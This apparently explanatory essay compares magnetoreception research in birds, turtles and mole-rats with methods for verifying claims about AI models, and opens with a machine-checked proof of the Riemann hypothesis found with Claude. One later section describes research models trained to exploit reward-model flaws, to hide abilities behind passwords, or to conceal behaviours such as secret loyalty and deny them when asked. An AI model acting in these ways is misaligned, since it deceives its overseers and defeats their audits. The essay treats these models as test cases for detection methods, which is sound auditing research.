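The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much larger example. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean* that Alpöge released a four-page note instead of a paper, along with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

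The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent programs checked the proof and accepted it.

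Only the first of these required people to understand the mathematics, and they needed to understand what the proof had to establish but not the 17 million lines that establish it.

Mathematicians knew that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was correct before they had a complete explanation of it in ordinary mathematical prose. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that machine checks of all 175,187 files in the original proof finished without errors on 21 November. Rubinstein also wrote a guide to the proof with several AI models. It had reached 265 pages by the following day but still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that also passed the checks.

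The checks confirm the result but don't show what strategy Claude used or how much of the work was Claude's rather than Alpöge's.

Someone also has to specify the right result. If the statement in Lean's library had a subtle mistake, the computers could have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem. Mathematicians could check the statement because they had understood the hypothesis for more than a century. Many results are harder to specify, and no program can check with the same certainty whether a model has given good medical advice or manipulated a user.

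Even a reliable test confirms an ability only on the tasks tried. A model that can tell which of two other models wrote a list of numbers might not be able to do the same with emails. If evaluators had a good description of what the model detects in the numbers, they could check whether emails contain it too, instead of having to repeat the test on emails and every other kind of text they care about.

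## False discoveries and the evidence that exposes them

A computer can't check a claim about what an organ or a neural network feature is for the way it can check a proof, step by step. Biologists have had good evidence since 1965 that some birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and researchers have since announced several candidates for the organ. Yet Lim, Goforth and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence for cephalic magnetic map receptors in sea turtles* that nobody has identified a magnetic receptor beyond doubt in any animal. Other researchers later worked out why some of the announcements were wrong, and people who study neural networks can easily make the same mistakes.

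### A sense with no known organ

Merkel and Wiltschko found that captive robins changed their heading when the magnetic field around them changed. Nimpf and Keays recount that Wolfgang and Roswitha Wiltschko found in 1972 that robins use the angle between the field and the ground and ignore the field's polarity. Later experimenters used coils with two windings. When the currents run in opposite directions, the magnetic fields cancel but the coil gives off the same heat and hum. If a bird changes its heading only when the fields add together, it must be responding to the field.

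This is convincing evidence of a sense, even without knowing which organ is responsible. The organ is harder to find than it was for bats or sharks because a magnetic field passes through the body almost unchanged. The receptor therefore needs no opening to the outside, could be anywhere in the body, and can't be plugged with wax.

An experimenter can still disturb the magnetic field around one part of an animal. Lim and colleagues trained young loggerhead turtles to associate a particular magnetic field with food, then attached a weak magnet to the head, the middle of the body or the rear. The turtles responded much less to the field only when the magnet was on the head. This suggests that turtles have magnetic receptors in the head, but it doesn't show which organ contains them.

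Two theories have dominated the search for how birds sense magnetic fields. One involves magnetite, an iron mineral. Some bacteria contain a chain of magnetite crystals, each about 50 millionths of a millimetre wide, that turns the cell like a compass needle. Similar crystals in an animal might pull on channels in a nerve cell. In support of this theory, a brief, strong magnetic pulse, which would remagnetise such crystals, changed the direction in which adult robins set off.

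The other theory involves cryptochrome, a light-sensitive protein in the eye. In this protein, light can produce pairs of electrons whose later reactions depend on the magnetic field. Migrating birds orient well in blue or green light but not in red, and weak radio-frequency fields disrupt their orientation, as the theory predicts. But Nimpf and Keays point out that the form of the protein that starts the reaction absorbs light only up to about 500 nanometres, while birds still orient in green light at 565. Laboratory tests on the bird protein also used a field of 30 millitesla, about 600 times as strong as the Earth's.

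### Six patches in the beak

Researchers had good reason to look for magnetite in the pigeon's beak, because pigeons did worse in magnetic tests after an operation that cut the branch of the trigeminal nerve serving the upper beak. In 2003 Gerta and Günther Fleissner and their colleagues reported six patches of iron-rich nerve endings there, which they had found with Prussian blue, a stain that turns iron blue. They described the endings as lying in particular planes, as the parts of a three-dimensional compass might. *Avian Magnetoreception* (Falkenberg, Fleissner and colleagues, 2010) reported similar structures in robins, garden warblers and chickens, and suggested that they were common to birds.

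The neuroscientist David Keays set out to study the patches further. "Everybody believed it," he told Science News in *Pigeon navigation finding called off-course* (2012). He and his colleagues cut the beaks of more than 200 pigeons into about 250,000 slices and stained them for iron. One pigeon had 108,000 iron-rich cells, while another of the same age and sex had about 200. A sense organ shouldn't vary this much between healthy animals.

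Another pigeon had an infected beak, with tens of thousands of iron-rich cells at the site of the infection. This suggested that the cells belonged to the immune system. Keays and colleagues tested the idea with further stains:

- Fewer than 0.1% of more than 2,500 iron-rich cells carried markers of nerve cells.
- About 95% carried markers found on macrophages, immune cells that swallow dead cells and store the iron from old blood.
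- A round structure that the Fleissners had interpreted as part of the magnetic apparatus was the cell's nucleus.

The Fleissners replied that failing to find the nerve endings did not prove that none existed, and that they had never claimed all iron-rich cells in the beak were magnetic sensors. But Henrik Mouritsen, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, looked at several hundred of the new samples and thought Keays was probably right.

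The original evidence seemed strong because the material, the nerve and the arrangement all fitted the theory, but iron is common in the body. It would have been more informative to ask early on whether the blue cells were nerve cells and whether every pigeon had similar numbers of them. The 2010 study extended the claim to more species, but both Fleissners co-wrote it, so it was not an independent check.

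### A stain that misses magnetite

Keays and colleagues had disproved the claim about the six patches, but their stain could not show whether the beak contained magnetite. In *Prussian blue technique is prone to yield false negative results*, Curdt, Haase and colleagues (2022) applied the same stain to magnetic bacteria, which are known to contain magnetite, and the crystals did not stain.

The stain failed even though researchers had calculated that it should work. A bacterium's chain of 15 crystals holds about 37 million of the iron ions that the stain reacts with. That is within the range for cuticulosomes, tiny balls of iron in birds' ears, which hold between 16 and 49 million and which the stain does reveal. A likely reason is that the acid in the stain dissolves large crystals too slowly, or that the membrane around each crystal keeps the stain out.

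A positive control is a sample known to contain what the investigator is looking for. Neither the Fleissners nor Keays and colleagues used a suitable one, so neither team could have expected to find bacteria-like magnetite in a beak even if it was there. Some researchers still suspect that the beak contains magnetic receptors. *The discovery of the use of magnetic navigational information* argues that they must be in that region, because numbing the upper beak stops a magnetic pulse from affecting birds.

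Moritz, Nath and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Multimodal imaging reveals no evidence for magnetite-based magnetoreceptors in the mole-rat eye*. Mole-rats prefer to nest in the magnetic south-east of an arena, but lose this preference if experimenters remove their eyes or numb the cornea. An earlier study had found iron-rich spots in the cornea of one mole-rat. Moritz and colleagues strengthened the stain until it coloured the crystals in magnetic bacteria, and tested their other imaging methods on the same bacteria.

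X-ray measurements of mole-rat corneas revealed 40 spots with enough iron to plausibly be sensors, but 33 of these also contained titanium or chromium, which suggests dirt from the laboratory. The search found no magnetite receptors in the cornea or retina. This result is much more informative than an ordinary failure to find something, because the same methods had already worked on bacteria.

### The protein compass

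In 2016, news outlets reported that a Chinese team had found a magnetic protein, MagR, that many animals might use as a compass. MagR forms a rod-shaped complex containing 40 iron atoms. The team reported that about 45% of isolated rods lay roughly parallel to the Earth's field.

Meister (2016), in *Physical limits to magnetogenetics*, calculated how strongly the Earth could turn such a rod. The smallest particles that stay magnetised at room temperature contain about a million closely packed iron atoms, so 40 scattered ones should have no permanent magnetism. Meister generously supposed that all 40 line up anyway. The strength of the resulting magnet, $m$, is then at most

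$$m = 40\sqrt{5 \times 7}\;\mu_B \approx 2 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J/T},$$

where $\mu_B$ is the Bohr magneton, the standard unit for the magnetism of an electron. The Earth's field $B$ is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ tesla. Comparing the energy available to turn the rod with $kT$, the energy of random motion due to heat, gives

$$\frac{mB}{kT} \approx \frac{1 \times 10^{-25}\ \text{J}}{4 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}} = 2.5 \times 10^{-5}.$$

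Heat disturbs the rod about 40,000 times as strongly as the Earth's field aligns it. Some rods would lie roughly parallel to the field by chance, so the reported 45% doesn't directly measure the field's effect. But an alignment this weak would be undetectable in any realistic number of rods.

The argument rules out the proposed explanation but not the observation. If the rods did line up, something else must have caused it, and Nimpf and Keays think magnetic contamination is the most likely cause. They add that vertebrates make MagR in every cell, which would be odd for a sensor. In a later experiment, reported in *MagR Alone Is Insufficient to Confer Cellular Calcium Responses to Magnetic Stimulation*, cells given the protein did not respond to magnets.

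Evaluators of AI models rarely have such a strong argument against an explanation. The closest example so far is a calculation showing that choosing among 32 steering vectors provides too little information to teach a model multiplication.

### A search of the whole brain

The beak and MagR studies each began with a favoured material. Two recent searches compared many places instead, and they pointed to different organs.

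Keays's group looked for brain cells that respond to a magnetic field. Smithsonian magazine's *Pigeons Rely on the Earth's Magnetic Field to Navigate* describes how the researchers put 13 pigeons, one at a time, in a rotating magnetic field for a little over an hour. They then made the brains transparent, looked for a protein that nerve cells produce after being active, and compared the results with those from birds that had not experienced the rotating field.

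*A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain* (Nordmann, Balay and colleagues, 2026; first published online in November 2025) reports activity mainly in the medial vestibular nuclei, which receive signals from the balance organs of the inner ear, and in part of the forebrain. Both also became active in darkness, so this response did not depend on light and probably did not come from cryptochrome in the eye.

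The location suggested a mechanism that Viguier had proposed in 1882. The inner ear contains three looped canals filled with a fluid that conducts electricity. When a bird turns its head in the Earth's magnetic field, the movement should produce a small voltage in the fluid. Nordmann and colleagues found hair cells in the canals that make the molecular parts needed to detect such a voltage. These include the sensitive electrical channels that sharks use to find prey, according to *Pigeons detect magnetic fields through their inner ear* (2025), a statement from LMU, the group's university.

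Earlier estimates put the electric field in the canals at 7.9 to 9.6 billionths of a volt per centimetre during natural head movements. Known electric senses can detect fields as weak as about 5 billionths. The natural field is therefore 1.6 to 1.9 times the threshold, a ratio that was also a useful test for the ampullae of sharks. Detecting this field is physically possible, but the margin is small and the threshold comes from other animals.

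The main gap is that nobody has disabled the channel and tested whether pigeons lose their magnetic sense. The channel might only help the ear with hearing and balance. *A minimal magnetosensory circuit in the pigeon brain* (Balay, 2024) lists tests of the channel's role as future work, and Ulrich Mueller, a neuroscientist outside the group, told reporters after publication that genetic tests were still necessary. Activity in the vestibular nuclei doesn't prove that the signal started in the ear, because these nuclei combine information from several senses.

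Eric Warrant, another outside biologist, called the work a technical tour de force but wanted to know which properties of the Earth's field the pigeons can sense this way. Keays describes the result as evidence for a "dark compass" that may exist alongside a light-dependent one.

### A search for magnetic tissue

The other group looked for magnetic material in several tissues, including the beak, eyes, muscle, spleen and liver. They vibrated samples in a magnetic field, which produces an electrical signal if the tissue is magnetic. *Pigeons May Sense Earth's Magnetic Field in the Liver* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the liver gave by far the strongest signal. The magnetic material was iron in macrophages, the same type of cell that had caused the confusion about the beak.

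The group then trained 34 pigeons to fly home from about 20 kilometres away. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How Do Pigeons Find Their Way Home?*, they gave about half the birds a drug that kills macrophages, then released the birds under a completely overcast sky. The untreated birds were home within 70 minutes, but the treated birds flew off in all directions and didn't return until the sun came out on another day.

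*Homing pigeon navigation relies on superparamagnetic macrophages under overcast conditions* (Lisowski, Quetting and colleagues, 2026) proposes that pigeons need these liver macrophages to find magnetic direction. In the best control, birds given the drug flew home normally in sunshine, so it had not simply made them too ill to fly. *An iron compass in the liver* (Liu, Fang and Sankowski, 2026) adds that the effect appeared on several overcast days over two years and that some of the macrophages lie within two thousandths of a millimetre of nerve fibres.

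Liu and colleagues also list gaps in the evidence. The drug kills macrophages throughout the body, so the experiment doesn't show that liver macrophages matter. Nobody has recorded a magnetic signal in the nearby nerves, explained how the cells would produce one quickly enough, or repeated the work independently. The flights they describe varied the weather and the macrophages, but not the magnetic field. If the proposal is right, a magnet that misleads untreated birds under cloud should have no effect on treated ones.

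Scientific American's *A new study says homing pigeon livers act like compasses* reports three specialists' doubts about the claim. Joe Kirschvink said that earlier models of sensors based on this kind of iron had reached a dead end, and that pigeons' motivation differs on sunny days. Carl Meyer saw no evidence that the iron responds strongly enough to activate a nerve. Pascal Malkemper, the senior author of the mole-rat study, found it surprising that losing the magnetic sense would leave pigeons so lost, since they also navigate by sight and smell, and wondered whether the drug had agitated them.

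The physical objection is serious. The iron in the liver is superparamagnetic: it is easy to magnetise but doesn't stay magnetised. Its magnetic direction settles only below about 12 kelvins, or −261 °C. Meister calculates that the energy of a particle of ferritin, the protein in which macrophages store iron, would vary with its orientation in the Earth's field by at most about $3 \times 10^{-31}$ joules, even if the particle could be magnetised in only one direction. More than ten billion particles would have to turn together as a rigid body for this to equal the energy of random motion. Lisowski's group suggests that neighbouring particles strengthen one another's magnetism, which would lower the number, but it has not shown that the effect is large enough.

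| | Brain search | Tissue search |
|---|---|---|
| What it measured | Recent activity of nerve cells | Magnetism of tissue |
| What stood out | Brain regions linked to the inner ear | Macrophages in the liver |
| Evidence from navigation | None | Treated birds were lost under cloud |
| Main missing step | Disabling the ear's channels | Removing only the liver cells and recording from the nerves |

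Neither group chose an organ in advance, but each could find only what its instruments detect. The tissue search would have missed a voltage in the ear, because the voltage requires no magnetic material. The brain search could reveal a sensor in the liver only through its effects on the brain. The results don't contradict each other, because pigeons may have several magnetic senses. The physical mechanism proposed for the inner ear is currently more plausible, but the only evidence from birds finding their way home supports the liver.

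### Labels from random networks

Like the blue stain, a method for studying neural networks can pick out something irrelevant or miss what it was supposed to find. An investigator can test for the first fault by applying the method to a network that has learned nothing.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations and had a language model label the features. In many cases, these labels scored about as well as labels for features from the trained models. An earlier control, in *Jumping Ahead*, had randomised the autoencoder instead of the model.

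The labels can be accurate because text contains patterns. For example, the word "Tuesday" enters a network as the same list of numbers each time. Random layers scramble the list but may leave it recognisable, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. The label "the word Tuesday" predicts the feature's activity very well, but it describes the text, not anything the network has learned.

Some features are much less likely to arise in a random network. For example, a random network is unlikely to represent an English sentence about Byzantine art and a French one about the Eastern Roman Empire similarly, because the sentences share few words. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a control and measuring how abstract each feature is.

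*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain. The scanner measured thousands of small regions, so a few were bound to look active by chance, and the analysis didn't correct enough for this.

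A search through millions of features has the same problem on a larger scale. One remedy is to shuffle the labels that assign inputs to groups, repeat the whole analysis many times and see how strong the best result usually is by chance. Nordmann and colleagues used a correction of this type in their study of pigeon brains. Méloux and colleagues warn that even experiments that intervene on a network can yield plausible explanations when the network is random. They recommend testing every explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

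Getting a better result on a trained network than on a random one is modest evidence. It suggests that training produced the feature, but not that the model uses it, as the race signal in the chest X-ray networks showed.

### Searching for planted traits

Researchers can test whether a method misses traits by planting one in a model as a positive control and checking whether the method finds it.

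In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The researchers had invented flaws for these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the model learned to exploit them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, tests of behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find it.

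This suggests that access matters, but four teams is a small sample. If one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance it would be the team without the weights. The training data also contained documents about the invented flaws that a team could read, but no such documents would exist for an ability that nobody has described.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested hidden abilities instead of hidden aims. Some of its models were password-locked, and others were made with a new method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the activations that an ability depends on unless the prompt contains the password. Better prompts recovered the abilities of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. When the circuit-broken model's hidden ability was writing code, only fine-tuning recovered it. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning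 wherever possible, though an evaluator then has to show that fine-tuning revealed the ability rather than created it.

Several methods from earlier sections have also faced planted traits:

| Method | Planted trait | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with weights and training data (Marks and colleagues) | Pleasing reward models | Found by 3 of 3 teams |
| Team with prompts only (Marks and colleagues) | Pleasing reward models | Not found by the 1 team |
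| Unsupervised steering (Mack and Turner) | Two conspicuous habits | 1 to 3 of 100 vectors revealed each |
| Unsupervised steering (Mack and Turner) | Multiplying instead of adding | No vector revealed it |
| Ten prompting tricks (Kane and colleagues) | Five bad behaviours | Distinguished 0 of 5 models from controls |
| Training 5% of parameters (Kane and colleagues) | The same five behaviours | Distinguished 5 of 5 |
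| Trained self-reports (Kutsyk and Zieliński) | Seven behaviours | Correct in at least one of five answers to 66% of questions |

The figures aren't a ranking of the methods, because they measure different things and the investigators had different amounts of help. Kane and colleagues, for instance, supplied examples related to the behaviour, while the teams in the auditing game had to work out what to look for.

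*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on the same 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different tools. It did best with tools that use other models to generate varied prompts, and tools for examining activations helped less. This is the opposite of what the auditing game suggested about access. Some tools also revealed useful evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent reach the right answer, perhaps because the agent failed to use them or to recognise the evidence.

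A success rate means little without a rate of false alarms. Suppose a method detects 70% of planted traits but also reports a trait in 30% of clean models. If one real model in ten has a hidden trait, the probability that a report is correct is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.21.$$

About four in five reports would be wrong, so tests with planted traits should include many models with nothing planted, and the investigators shouldn't know which models these are.

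### Are planted traits too easy?

People thought of every trait planted in these tests, so each one has a name, and an investigator or a judging model can recognise it. Researchers also usually add the trait in a short round of training, so it may leave a more concentrated trace than an ability that developed gradually during the original training. A method could therefore find every planted trait and still miss an ability for which nobody has a concept.

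Unsupervised steering found a love of cheese but not a change in arithmetic. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to investigate than models that had learned it from examples, and also training models not to confess made the search harder still. A success rate therefore depends on how the researchers planted the trait as well as on the search method.

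Planted traits are still useful for rejecting methods. If a method can't find a trait that people can name and researchers recently added, there is little reason to trust it to find a stranger one. A high success rate on planted traits is better treated as an optimistic estimate of how often the method would find stranger ones.

Researchers could make the tests more realistic by planting a rule in a model that no one would naturally describe. A program could generate an arbitrary rule, such as one that depends on a random combination of token positions, and train the model to use it. The program could then check whether investigators can predict the model's answers, so nobody would have to name the rule.

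### Ranking the evidence

Evidence that an ability exists is different from evidence about what produces it. Merkel and Wiltschko's robins established the magnetic sense without an organ. In the same way, repeated success on new tasks, with ordinary cues and memorised answers excluded, is enough to establish that a model has an ability. The following kinds of evidence concern the further claim that a particular part produces it, from suggestive to decisive:

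1. **The part looks suitable.** The beak had iron in the right place, and a feature may have a neat label. Random networks can produce neat labels too.
2. **The part passes controls.** It doesn't appear in random networks or shuffled data, and the method finds similar parts where they are known to exist. The part is then probably real, but its function is still unknown.
3. **The part is active at the right time.** Nordmann and colleagues have this evidence for brain regions connected to the inner ear. The activity might start elsewhere or have no effect on behaviour.
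4. **Removing the part ruins the performance.** A matched operation that leaves the part working must not have the same effect. The liver study comes close, but its drug also killed macrophages outside the liver.
5. **Restoring the part brings the performance back.** Griffin and Galambos's bats could steer again when the seal over their mouths cracked. In a network, an investigator can put the original activations back and check that replacements of the same size don't work.
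6. **The explanation predicts surprising results, and an independent team confirms them.** The predictions should include failures and confusions, as Lissmann and Machin's theory of the electric fish did. No proposed magnetic organ in birds has reached this level.
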